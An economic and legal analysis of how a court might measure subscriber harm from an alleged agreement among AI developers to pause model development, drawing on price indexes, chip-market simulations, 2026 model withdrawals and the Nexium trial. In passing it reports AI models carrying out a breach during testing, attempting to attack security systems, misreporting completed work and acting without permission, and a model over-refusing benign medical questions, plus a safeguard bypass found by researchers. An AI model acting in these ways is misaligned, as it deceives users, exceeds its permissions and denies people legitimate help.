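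But the algorithmic part includes both more efficient software for serving existing models, which a pause would leave alone, and new models that reach an old level of performance with less computing. Whether a pause stops those new models depends on the wording of the agreement. The largest monthly falls in Zhu's index came when small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1 mini went on sale. The example pause forbids only more capable models, so developers could keep releasing cheaper ones. Tabarrok notes that frontier developers are making each level of performance cheaper, as OpenAI did with Luna. An agreement to stop all training would end this, and new models would then come only from developers outside the agreement.

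Lower costs may not lead to lower prices, because developers of closed models rarely cut the price of an existing model and might keep the savings from better hardware. They would have less reason to cut prices while chips are scarce, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand still exceeds supply. But a pause would free chips from training, and developers could use them to answer more questions or raise subscribers' usage limits.

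Outside competition would probably force some price cuts, but not for everyone. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* models a closed developer facing a cheap open-source rival. Customers who value AI least switch to the rival, those who value it most stay with the premium product, and the closed developer does best by cutting prices for the customers in between. A pause could therefore leave mid-range users with part of the normal price decline and the most demanding users with neither a better model nor a lower price.

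### A 20% improvement that does not arrive

For the example pause, suppose that without the agreement the value subscribers got for each dollar would have risen steadily, reaching 20% above its starting level by the end of month six. This equals a fall of about 31% a year in the quality-adjusted price, near the low end of Zhu's range. Suppose also that the pause stops the improvement completely. Subscribers spend $200 million a month, so they lose:

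| Month | Average shortfall | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.7% | $3.3 million |
| 2 | 5.0% | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 8.3% | $16.7 million |
| 4 | 11.7% | $23.3 million |
| 5 | 15.0% | $30.0 million |
| 6 | 18.3% | $36.7 million |
| **Total** | **10.0%** | **$120 million** |

The shortcut is to multiply the average shortfall of 10% by the $1.2 billion that subscribers spend, which gives a loss of $120 million. This happens to match the earlier estimate for a single model delayed by six months, but half of that earlier loss came after the pause, whereas this loss occurs entirely during it.

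A court that awarded a quality-adjusted overcharge would arrive at a slightly lower figure. If a dollar would have bought 20% more performance, the same performance would have cost 83 cents, a saving of 17%. The overcharge averages 8.8% over the six months, or $106 million.

If half the improvement continues because of better hardware, more efficient serving and price competition, value per dollar still rises 10% by the end of month six. The average shortfall is then 5%, and the loss is $60 million. With the shares from Gundlach and colleagues instead, the loss would be about $84 million for science and $58 million for mathematics.

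When improvements would have arrived matters as much as the split. They usually come in steps, and half the fall in Zhu's index over a year and a half came in two months. If one model would have brought the whole 20% on the first day of the pause, subscribers would lose $240 million during the pause, compared with almost nothing if it would have come on the last day. In both cases, they would be 20% behind when the pause ended, which would cost them $40 million a month until the developers caught up.

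Customers would also have bought more at a lower quality-adjusted price. For buyers who pay by the token and spend the same $1.2 billion, the purchases they didn't make are worth less than $10 million, assuming an elasticity of 1.11. The overcharge is therefore a fairly complete measure of their loss, at least when the price change is this small.

The assumed 20% matters far more. The next table applies the published rates to the same $1.2 billion, assuming that the quality-adjusted price would have fallen smoothly and that the pause stops the whole decline:

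| Source of the normal rate | Fall per year | Overcharge in six months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zhu, same models over time | 7% | $21 million |
| Zhu, lowest hedonic estimate | 29% | $96 million |
| Zhu, main hedonic estimate | 40% | $141 million |
| Zhu, highest hedonic estimate | 59% | $231 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues, factor of 5 | 80% | $376 million |
| Roodman, factor of 13 | 92% | $524 million |

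The last two figures are too high for most subscribers. They measure how quickly an old level of performance gets cheaper, and someone who pays for the latest model gains little when last year's becomes almost free. The figures fit a business that needs a fixed standard of work and buys it wherever it is cheapest. But such a business is more likely to use an API, and the class in *Buist* covers only subscribers.

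Zhu's hedonic estimates are better suited here because they value an improvement by what buyers pay for better models. But they too come from API list prices and leave out consumer subscriptions. Defendants would also point out that in the most recent data, from January to July 2026, Zhu's main index did not fall, although developers kept releasing better models. An expert who treated those seven months as the normal pace of price decline would estimate an overcharge of zero.

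## Intel and AMD: what rivalry adds to quality and takes off price

Price data show what customers paid, but not what developers would have charged or invented with less competition. To estimate that, economists sometimes build a structural model, a set of equations for how buyers choose products and how companies choose prices and research budgets. They fit the equations to a real market, change one condition, and simulate the result.

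In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) simulated the market for personal computer processors, 95% of which came from Intel or AMD, as it would have been without AMD. They found that chips would have improved slightly faster, but higher prices would have left buyers about $12 billion a year worse off. A pause would do almost the reverse, since it would stop improvement but leave developers free to compete on price. The same method could simulate a pause.

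### A chip market with one rival missing

In the model, Intel and AMD each choose a price and a research budget every quarter. A bigger budget raises the chance that a company's chip will be 20% faster in the next quarter. A dollar of research raises that chance more for the company that is behind, because catching up is easier than inventing something new. Buyers compare the new chips with the one they already own, and either upgrade or wait for something better or cheaper. The companies and buyers all plan ahead, and the model assumes that their expectations are right on average.

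Goettler and Gordon had data for the 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004 on prices, sales, production costs, research spending and processor speeds, as well as household surveys of which chips people owned. Their model has seven main unknowns, such as how much buyers value speed and how efficiently each company turns research into better chips. They chose the values that made the simulated market most like the real one on 15 measures. The match was reasonable but not exact. Intel's average price was $206 in the simulation and $220 in reality, while AMD's was $123 in the simulation and $100 in reality.

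These values imply that buyers would pay about $51 more for a 20% faster chip that they will use for four years, and $194 more for an Intel chip than for an equally fast AMD one. In the model, this preference for Intel accounts for AMD's small market share even when AMD's chips were faster.

Goettler and Gordon then ran each version of the market 10,000 times, for 300 quarters each. In one version Intel faced no rival, and in another it faced an identical copy of itself:

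| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Two Intels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average price | $194 | $297 | $147 |
| Quarters in which the best chip improves | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| Research spending per quarter | $830 million | $1,672 million | $652 million |
| Total consumer surplus | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion | $3,012 billion |
| Total profits | $408 billion | $567 billion | $400 billion |

Without AMD, consumer surplus is $121 billion lower over the simulation, or about $12 billion a year. Research spending doubles, but innovation is only 4.2% faster, which supports Rapp's warning that a research budget is a poor measure of innovation.

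### Competing with chips already sold

Intel would innovate faster without AMD because chips hardly wear out. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine, so even a monopolist would have had to compete with the chips it had already sold. If it stopped improving its chips, most of its customers would have no reason to buy again. A monopolist can also charge more for each upgrade, which makes research more profitable.

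Chatbot subscribers don't own the product and pay for it again every month. If a monopolist stopped improving its chatbot, most subscribers could keep paying for the old one, so the pressure to improve would have to come mainly from rivals. A downloaded open-weight model is the closest equivalent to an old chip because it also never wears out, but few subscribers have one, and it did not come from the company whose service they pay for.

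The AI market is also growing faster than the processor market that Goettler and Gordon modeled. They found that a monopolist would innovate less than two competitors if enough first-time buyers arrived, because it could earn enough from them without persuading existing owners to upgrade. They assumed that new buyers equal to 2.6% of the market arrived each quarter. In the surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the number of Americans using generative AI grew by about 6% a quarter between July 2025 and March 2026.

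The finding that less competition speeds up innovation probably does not carry over to subscriptions, but this is uncertain because durability has more than one effect. When Goettler and Gordon let chips lose quality over time, innovation slowed more with two competitors than with a monopolist, but consumers' gain from competition grew.

### The inverted U

Economists who follow Schumpeter have argued for decades with those who follow Arrow about whether competition helps innovation. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) offered a compromise, finding that innovation first rose with competition and then fell, in an inverted U. The paper compared profit margins with patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, using data on 311 firms in 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994. Innovation peaked at an average profit margin of about 5%, close to the median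 in the data.

In their explanation, the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the competitors' technology is. Two companies with equally good technology earn little when competition is fierce, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A company that is far behind has less reason to catch up, because it would then face that fierce competition. As competition increases, more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged follower, and innovation eventually falls.

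Goettler and Gordon (2014), in *Competition and product innovation in dynamic oligopoly*, found a similar pattern in a model closer to subscriptions, where buyers do not keep the products and companies can enter or leave. They chose the model's values rather than estimating them from a real industry. Innovation rose as products became closer substitutes, then fell once the followers gave up and the leader relaxed. This fall almost disappeared if newcomers had even a 10% chance of entering at the leader's level. Meta came close to entering at that level with its Muse Spark model.

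Even for computer chips, the estimated effect of rivalry on innovation depends on the model. Zhao (2022), in *Essays on the Relationship Between Competition and Innovation*, used largely the same data on Intel and AMD but let companies save up improvements and choose when to release them. In that model, the companies invested 12% more on average with AMD in the market than Intel did alone, and the best chip improved about 9% faster. Saving up improvements makes it easier to avoid launching at a bad time, so a rival discourages research less.

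Zhao's model is less convincing in other respects. Its buyers do not look ahead, and its simulated Intel spends only 0.5% of revenue on research, compared with 11% in reality. But both studies found that competition from AMD made consumers better off by a similar amount, 4.2% in Goettler and Gordon's and 4.7% in Zhao's. They agreed on this despite disagreeing about innovation because both found that AMD kept prices down. Most of the harm from a pause would come from lost innovation, so models that disagreed about innovation would also disagree about the harm.

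The inverted U describes how much research companies choose to do, so it would do little to defend an agreement to stop. It could matter more after the pause if the weaker developers had caught up with the leader. They would then all restart at a similar level, which is when Aghion and colleagues expect competition to encourage innovation most. Developers might then recover some of the lost progress sooner.

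### Simulating a pause

A monopolist or a merged company controls both price and research, but in the example pause the four developers would still set their prices separately. To simulate the pause, an economist would keep all four developers, set their chance of releasing a better model to zero for two quarters, and let each choose its own price. The but-for world would be the same simulation with research unrestricted.

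Goettler and Gordon ran a more extreme version of this experiment, in which no company could ever innovate again. With two competing companies, consumer surplus was about 40% lower than with innovation, while profits were about 15% higher. Much of the companies' research spending had gone into taking customers from each other, so both did better when neither could do research. This result counts against developers' claims that a pause would be a sacrifice, although a permanent ban on innovation is very different from six months without new models.

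By a rough calculation, a six-month stop would have cost buyers about $66 billion if every later chip had also arrived six months late. That is more than half of what they gained from AMD's presence over the entire simulation. Each 20% improvement in Intel's best chip was worth about $55 billion to buyers, counting all the later chips that built on it, and half a year of normal progress was about 1.2 such improvements. The loss would have been much smaller if the companies had caught up afterwards.

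### Would prices fall or rise?

During a pause, the leading developer could not pull further ahead. If the agreement let the others improve until they matched the best existing model, the products would become more alike, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for the leader's. In the chip data, Intel tended to charge more when its lead over AMD was larger, while AMD tended to charge less. The average price was about a quarter lower when Intel competed with a copy of itself, though the copy had Intel's brand as well as its technology. If the agreement instead required each developer to stay at its current level, the gaps between the four would stay the same, and any downward pressure on prices would have to come from outsiders catching up.

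Chip buyers would have some extra protection, because once most of them owned the latest chip, a company with nothing better to offer would have to cut its price to sell many more. AI subscribers would not have this protection, because they have to keep paying for access to the same model.

Prices could also rise. When products stop changing, competitors can more easily track one another's prices and learn that rivals will match a cut, so each may stop cutting without discussing it. Economists call this tacit coordination. The regular contact needed to monitor a pause might make it even easier, especially if the developers learned about one another's costs or plans. Section 1 does not forbid companies from independently following each other's prices, but subscribers could argue that the pause made the price rise possible and include it in their damages claim.

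Developers might not pass savings on research to customers. The most profitable price depends on demand and on the cost of serving one more subscriber, and cancelling a training run changes neither directly. If the four developers saved $180 million but left the price at $20, they would keep all the savings, and subscribers would still lose $120 million from the delayed model. Prices would be more likely to fall if the developers used the spare chips to serve customers more cheaply.

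Small price changes would greatly change the estimate. If competition brought the price down to $18 for the six months, subscribers would save $120 million and have no net loss. If coordination raised it to $22, their loss would double to $240 million. An expert who considered only the missing model could therefore overlook half of the harm or claim harm where there was none.

### Fitting the model to AI developers

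To build such a model for chatbots, an economist would need at least:

- the price and usage limits of each plan, including discounts and free versions
- the number of people who joined, cancelled or switched each month, and which other chatbots they used
- the cost of serving each type of customer
- research spending on each model, including failed and cancelled training runs
- the dates when each model finished training, passed its safety tests and went on sale
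- a measure of quality that stays comparable as models improve

The companies hold most of this information, although a court could order them to hand it over. Public data cover only a small part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of paid language model use. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, estimated demand from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two randomly chosen models. This is a good way to find out which answers people prefer, but visitors pay nothing, so their choices do not show how much they would pay for a better one.

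Even the companies' own records might not show how subscribers respond to price. Intel's average price ranged from $157 to $291 in the chip data, whereas ChatGPT's standard subscription has stayed at about $20 since it began. By September 2026, OpenAI had also been selling ChatGPT subscriptions for only about 14 quarters, compared with the 48 quarters of data available to Goettler and Gordon.

Chatbot users are also harder to model than chip buyers, who each own one processor at a time in Goettler and Gordon's model. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, but Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate on one. Someone who already pays for both ChatGPT and Claude would lose less from a delay at one of them, but a pause that covered both would remove that protection.

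### What the defendants would attack

A defence expert could start by challenging how well the model fits the data. Goettler and Gordon acknowledge that a formal statistical test rejects their model, and say this is normal because no manageable model can reproduce a real market perfectly. Economists generally accept that answer, but a judge might be as strict as Judge Donato was with the Facebook users' expert.

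Goettler and Gordon also never observed the market without AMD. Their estimate of what Intel would have done alone comes entirely from their equations, as would any estimate of the effects of four AI developers pausing together for the first time. They assume that companies maximise profit and correctly anticipate one another's behaviour. That is a reasonable description of Intel, but AI developers may train models at a loss to impress investors, or delay one because they think it is dangerous. An estimate that left out such delays would overstate how quickly the developers would have released new models without an agreement.

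The results can also change a lot when economists revise their assumptions. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, simulated mergers among hard disk drive makers and broadly supported the usual practice of blocking mergers once only three firms remain. Their 2016 draft had recommended blocking them once five remained. In Goettler and Gordon's model, exclusion can even help consumers, who did best in the simulations when AMD could not reach 40% of buyers. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle claims that it had shut AMD out of part of the market.

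A plaintiff's expert would have one advantage over Goettler and Gordon, because short breaks in progress occur in ordinary data. In more than a fifth of the quarters they studied, the best chip did not improve. AI developers also go months between major releases, and their records would show how many subscribers left during those months and whether the developers offered discounts to keep them. The expert could fit the simulation to this behaviour. But subscribers who leave during an ordinary gap can often find something newer elsewhere, which would be harder if all the leading developers had stopped.

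## AI models delayed, withdrawn and released in 2026

Economists can check simulations of a pause against several real interruptions in 2026. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best model for 19 days. In August OpenAI slowed the training of its next models, and in September it dropped one that had failed safety tests. These interruptions show how customers and rivals behave when a new model is missing, although none was an agreement between competitors. The releases that followed also allow a first check on the claim in *Buist* that the developers slowed down together.

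### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators considered the order the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model.

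The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but trained a new filter to block the method. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The suspension is useful evidence because neither Anthropic nor its customers chose the dates. If users' work changed on June 12 and changed back on July 1, the most likely cause is the loss of the model. The suspension also resembles the example pause in that customers kept access to Anthropic's older models.

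Economists use an event study to compare what happened after a dated event with what they would otherwise have expected. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied pull requests, the proposed code changes that a project accepts by merging them. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 and never tried Fable. Leaving out the adjustments for individual developers and calendar days, the calculation is:

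E = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is the share of Fable users' pull requests merged within seven days, and B is the same share for the other developers. The subscript 1 marks the periods when Fable was available, and 0 marks the suspension. Subtracting the second difference removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday.

The estimated effect was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from –1.4 to 4.3. Fable had scored 80.0% on a well-known coding benchmark, against 69.2% for Opus, but there was no clear gain in finished work. Hua also found no gain after five ordinary model upgrades, and thinks this is probably because developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do.

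Defendants would welcome this result, but it doesn't show that the missing model was worthless. Projects had merged about 93% of the Fable users' pull requests even before Fable's release, which left little room for improvement, and in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own. A developer who finished the same work in half the time would look no more productive by this measure. Hua also compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable's release, when the true effect should have been zero, and found a difference of 2.6 points, larger than the main estimate.

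The uncertainty range also matters when the disputed sum is $2 a month. The Fable users opened about five pull requests a day. When all of these are counted, Hua's upper limit is a gain of 3.3 points, or roughly five more merged changes a month, for which a professional developer might pay much more than $2.

For other work, the loss may have been close to zero. On a test of business knowledge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Fable 5 scored 88.0% and the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%.

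### Where Fable's users went

The suspension could also help to define the market. A diversion ratio is the share of a product's lost customers who go to a particular rival:

D = customers the rival gains from the withdrawal / customers the withdrawn product loses

In a case against four developers, the important figure is the share of departing users who would go to companies outside the agreement. Suppose 100 people stopped using ChatGPT, of whom 60 moved to Claude, Gemini or Grok, 25 moved to Kimi or Meta's assistant, and 15 gave up on chatbots. That share would be 25%.

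Many of Fable's users stayed with Anthropic. Among the pull requests that Hua could link to Claude, Fable's share fell from 82.3% to 0.9% during the suspension, while Opus 4.8 had 74.6%. Opus 4.8 had at most 17.7% before, so it gained between 70% and 92% of the share that Fable lost. But these figures cover only work done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they leave out any work that developers moved to Codex, OpenAI's equivalent.

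*Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) looked for switching between companies in the OpenRouter data. These are the shares of input tokens for five of them:

| Company | Week before Fable's release | Week of release | Last week of June | Change since release, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | –3.1 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | –2.4 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | –1.4 |
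| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |

Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points after the week of Fable's release, and Z.ai's rose 6.7. Dividing Z.ai's gain by Anthropic's loss gives a diversion ratio of 216%, which is impossible because a rival cannot take more customers from a product than the product lost. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on June 16 at a tenth of Fable's price and would have gained users anyway.

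The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was about 5% lower than in the week of Fable's release, but about 23% higher than in the week before the release. An expert with access to account records could get a better estimate by tracking Fable users and comparing them with Opus users who had not used Fable. If 12% of the Fable users and 8% of the others took up GLM-5.2, the withdrawal would explain only the four-point difference.

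Even a good estimate would not apply directly to a coordinated pause. The government removed one company's newest model, so customers who left could still try OpenAI's or Google's best models. In the example pause, those companies would have stopped improving their models too. More customers might stay because the alternatives were no newer, or more might switch to companies outside the pause because only those companies had new models.

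### A rival's release and the price of Fable

After the suspension, Fable's users were slow to return, and only 26.9% of their Claude pull requests named the model in the first half of July. Part of the drop is an artefact of Hua's sample, which consisted of people who used Fable in its first three days, when many were presumably trying it out. The product had also become worse, because Anthropic's new filter blocked harmless coding requests more often and subscribers could use only half of their weekly usage limit on Fable.

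That allowance was supposed to end on July 7, after which subscribers would have to pay extra. Anthropic moved the date to July 12 while OpenAI prepared the wide release of GPT-5.6, which the US government had also held up, according to Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way*. OpenAI then temporarily lifted one of its usage limits. From July 20, Anthropic permanently included Fable in its more expensive plans and gave subscribers to the cheaper ones a one-time $100 credit. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) thought competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable.

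If he is right, the release of GPT-5.6 improved the terms for Claude subscribers within weeks, though no list price changed. A pause that kept GPT-5.6 off the market could therefore have denied Claude subscribers those better terms, even if Anthropic had no new model to delay. An estimate that values only the missing models would omit this loss. But Anthropic's original plan reflected a shortage of computing power, so extra capacity may explain part of the improvement.

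### OpenAI slows down and then drops a model

OpenAI's interruptions followed the Hugging Face breach in July. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model carried out the breach during an internal test (MacRumors, 2026). In early August, OpenAI slowed work on another model, Astra, because of its hacking ability. An official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the White House voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

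OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, for two weeks, the company did no reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

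It is unclear how long this delayed customers' access to Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. If Astra came out two weeks late and was worth the usual $2 a month to each of ten million subscribers, they lost about $9 million in total. But the large run was for future versions of Astra, so any delay to it would have affected customers in the autumn. An expert who compared release dates before and after September could then blame the alleged agreement for time that OpenAI had lost in August.

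OpenAI also appears to have decided on the August pause alone. Anthropic said at the time that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed certain safeguards, and *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. This helps OpenAI argue that it would have acted the same way later without any agreement.

OpenAI needed that argument on September 28, ten days after the subscribers sued, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest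 with users about what it had done and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools.

The test results are enough to explain this decision, and the August pause suggests that OpenAI would have taken them seriously without the agreement. The plaintiffs could still argue that the agreement caused the decision. Internal messages would be more informative than the dates. If they showed that managers were ready to release the model until a competitor promised to hold back too, they would support the plaintiffs' argument.

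### Did progress slow after September?

The developers kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Sonnet 5.5 six days later. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to its safety documentation on September 22 and a set of always-on agents built on GPT-6 Astra a week later, according to its change log (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-6.2 followed in mid-November, when Artificial Analysis ranked its Astra version second to Claude Fable 5.2. On November 18 Google released its fourth Gemini model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

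This record is hard to reconcile with an agreement to stop releasing models. It is weaker evidence against an agreement to stop training them, because developers must have trained the September models before Amodei published his essay on September 12, and may have trained some of the November ones by then. An agreement to slow the pace would be even harder to detect. If a company normally released a model every two months and the agreement stretched that interval by 20%, the next model would be only 12 days late. After a year, customers would have had five new models instead of six.

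A before-and-after test could measure capability instead of counting releases. According to Raschka's figures, the best closed model had reached 323 points by about June 9, 337 by September 1 and 368 by December 3. The top score rose by roughly 5 points a month in the summer and 10 a month in the autumn, so the pace of progress appears to have doubled after the alleged agreement.

This result could easily change, because 323 and 337 are the scores of the open-weight models that Raschka was matching and are therefore minimums for the closed ones. If Claude Fable 5.1 scored 350 in September, progress would have been close to 10 points a month before the alleged agreement and 6 after it, a slowdown of about 40%. The summer is also a poor baseline because the government held back two models then and OpenAI interrupted its training.

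If Meta, Moonshot and Amazon improved at their usual pace while the four defendants slowed, general problems such as a chip shortage could not explain the difference. But outside developers that learn from the defendants' models might slow down with them, which would hide the pause's effect in this comparison.

Public scores also leave out models that companies don't release. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but will never appear in a series of released models, so such a series would show no progress on OpenAI's flagship between September and November. Conversely, a developer that had stopped training could still appear to be training for months while it released models it had already finished. A court would therefore need the start and end dates of each training run.

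By December 2026, the subscribers could not claim that AI model releases had stopped. They could still argue that progress would have been faster without the agreement, but they would have to show which models were late, a problem that decided the Nexium trial.

### A more capable model can be a worse product

GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have scored well on many benchmarks, and price indexes based on those scores would have counted its release as an improvement, though its customers might have disagreed. A model that falsely reports having finished a task wastes its user's time and possibly money, so V, the most that a subscriber would pay, should account for honesty.

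Suppose a subscriber gives a model 20 tasks a month, and a new model's extra ability is worth $2 a month to them. The old model falsely reports success on 1% of tasks and the new one on 3%, and each false report costs the subscriber $10. The new model then causes 0.4 more false reports a month, which cost $4, so it is worth $2 a month less than the old one. Delaying its release by six weeks would save ten million subscribers $30 million, but an expert who looked only at ability would calculate a $30 million loss.

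This adjustment needs evidence about the particular model, and it can also favour the plaintiffs. OpenAI tested whether models given nearly impossible tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A general pause in August would have left customers with GPT-5.6 Sol. The example pause holds back all more capable models, so it would also delay safer ones.

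Safeguards can lower a model's quality. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused to answer 99.4% of a set of rare-disease diagnosis questions, while Opus 4.8 and two other models refused none. The refusals may have protected other people from misuse, but they made the newer model nearly useless to a doctor with such a question.

### Benefits to buyers and benefits to everyone else

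The Supreme Court rejected the engineers' safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It reasoned that competition generally improves every part of a bargain, including safety, because clients who care about safe designs can pay for them. The Court added that the policy of the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

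That still allows for safety gains to a product's own buyers. If two developers agreed on a test for deception and customers trusted their models more, competition would work better because buyers would know what they were choosing. Developers could argue that the market rewards honesty too little because subscribers can't detect a dishonest model themselves. This is a reasonable argument for shared testing and published results, but a weaker one for stopping work, especially since OpenAI dropped its dishonest model without needing a rival to do the same.

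The developers also have to explain why a less restrictive form of cooperation would not be enough. On June 30, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the ways people get around safeguards. The draft scale rates each method by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily people could discover it. Companies could use such a scale to compare dangers without delaying any model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had mentioned work of this kind before Amodei's essay, which makes it more plausible that their earlier contacts were innocent.

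Gains to outsiders are harder to count as offsets to consumer harm. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the city's second- and third-largest banks wanted to merge, partly to compete with New York banks for large loans and to attract business to Philadelphia. The Supreme Court held that benefits in one market could not excuse harm in another, and that no "ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits" could justify the merger. By this reasoning, safer computer networks for companies like Hugging Face would not make up for a worse chatbot.

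*Philadelphia National Bank* was a merger case under the Clayton Act, and how far it applies under Section 1 is less certain. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the lower courts weighed harm to college athletes against benefits to sports fans. The Supreme Court declined to say whether this was proper because the parties had not disputed it. Developers could also cite *American Express*, where the Court treated cardholders and merchants as part of one market, but the victim of a cyberattack has no similar role in a chatbot subscription.

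European law is somewhat more open to wider benefits. Under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission can count benefits to society, mainly environmental ones, if the affected customers substantially overlap with the people who benefit and the customers' share of the benefit makes up for their loss.

### The case for treating catastrophe differently

Subscribers would be among the victims of a worldwide catastrophe, so a pause that prevented one would benefit them too. In the example pause, they lose $120 million, or $12 each. If a catastrophe would kill them all and each life is valued at $10 million, roughly what US agencies use when they assess safety rules, then lowering the chance of catastrophe by a little over one in a million would outweigh that loss, even counting only subscribers' lives.

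The calculation is easy, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk from AI. Some critics would say a pause increases the risk by letting less careful developers catch up. A judge who accepted the calculation would be relying almost entirely on the defendants' own estimate of how dangerous their products are.

Still, *Engineers* arguably should not settle the matter. A client can pay for a stronger building, but a subscriber who chooses a careful AI developer could still be killed, along with everybody else, by a careless one. Competition therefore gives each company too little reason to prevent such a catastrophe. A court also could not repair the damage afterwards, as it can when a cartel has overcharged its customers.

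The first of these arguments is less novel than it looks, because people who walk under a badly designed bridge did not choose the engineer either, and the Court still left that problem to lawmakers. The scale and irreversibility of the potential harm are the stronger distinction. Even so, a court could answer that public authorities are able to act, since the government took Fable 5 off the market within days of its release. The developers could fairly reply that, according to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the danger and older models could find the flaws behind it.

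## The Nexium trial: proving what would have launched, and when

If a court rejected the developers' safety defence, subscribers would still have to prove that the pause had harmed them. Buyers of the heartburn drug Nexium failed at this step in 2014. A federal jury in Massachusetts found that AstraZeneca, which makes the drug, had struck an anticompetitive deal with a rival. But the buyers didn't convince the jury that a cheaper version would otherwise have gone on sale sooner, so the two companies still on trial owed them nothing.

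### Paying a rival to wait

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug and usually costs much less. To sell one in the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the brand's patents are still in force, the company can tell the FDA that they are invalid or that its product does not infringe them. The brand-name company usually sues, and the lawsuit normally blocks approval for 30 months. The first company to challenge the patents this way gets 180 days of sales before the FDA will approve another challenger's generic.

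Many of these suits settle. In a reverse payment settlement, the patent holder pays the accused infringer to delay its launch. In a hypothetical example, a brand-name drug earns its maker $100 million a month, but once a generic arrives, the brand earns $40 million and the generic $20 million. The brand's maker could pay the challenger $30 million a month to stay off the market, and both would be better off at the buyers' expense. If the challenger was the first to file, its delay also delays every generic maker that filed after it. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that such payments, when large and unexplained, can violate antitrust law under the rule of reason.

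The payment can be a promise instead of cash. A brand-name company can sell its own drug without the brand name, as an "authorized generic", and compete with the first challenger during its 180 days. A promise not to do so can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

To calculate the overcharge, buyers start from the date on which a generic would have arrived without the deal:

O = M × Q × (B − G)

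M is the number of months between the but-for launch date and the actual one, Q is the quantity per month that buyers would have switched to the generic, and B and G are the brand and generic prices. Nexium's US sales were at least $3 billion a year, or $250 million a month. Assuming generics would have taken 80% of those purchases at half the price, buyers would have saved $100 million a month. The overcharge before trebling would be about $2.7 billion if generics would have launched in February 2012 instead of late May 2014, and zero if the but-for date was also May 2014.

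### What each side said about the launch date

The Indian company Ranbaxy was the first to challenge the Nexium patents, in 2005. According to the First Circuit's *In re Nexium (Esomeprazole) Antitrust Litigation* (2016), Ranbaxy settled with AstraZeneca in April 2008 and agreed not to launch its generic until May 27, 2014. Two of the patents expired that day, though others ran until 2018. AstraZeneca promised not to sell an authorized generic during Ranbaxy's 180-day exclusivity period and gave it manufacturing and distribution contracts. Two other generic makers, Teva and Dr. Reddy's, later accepted the same launch date.

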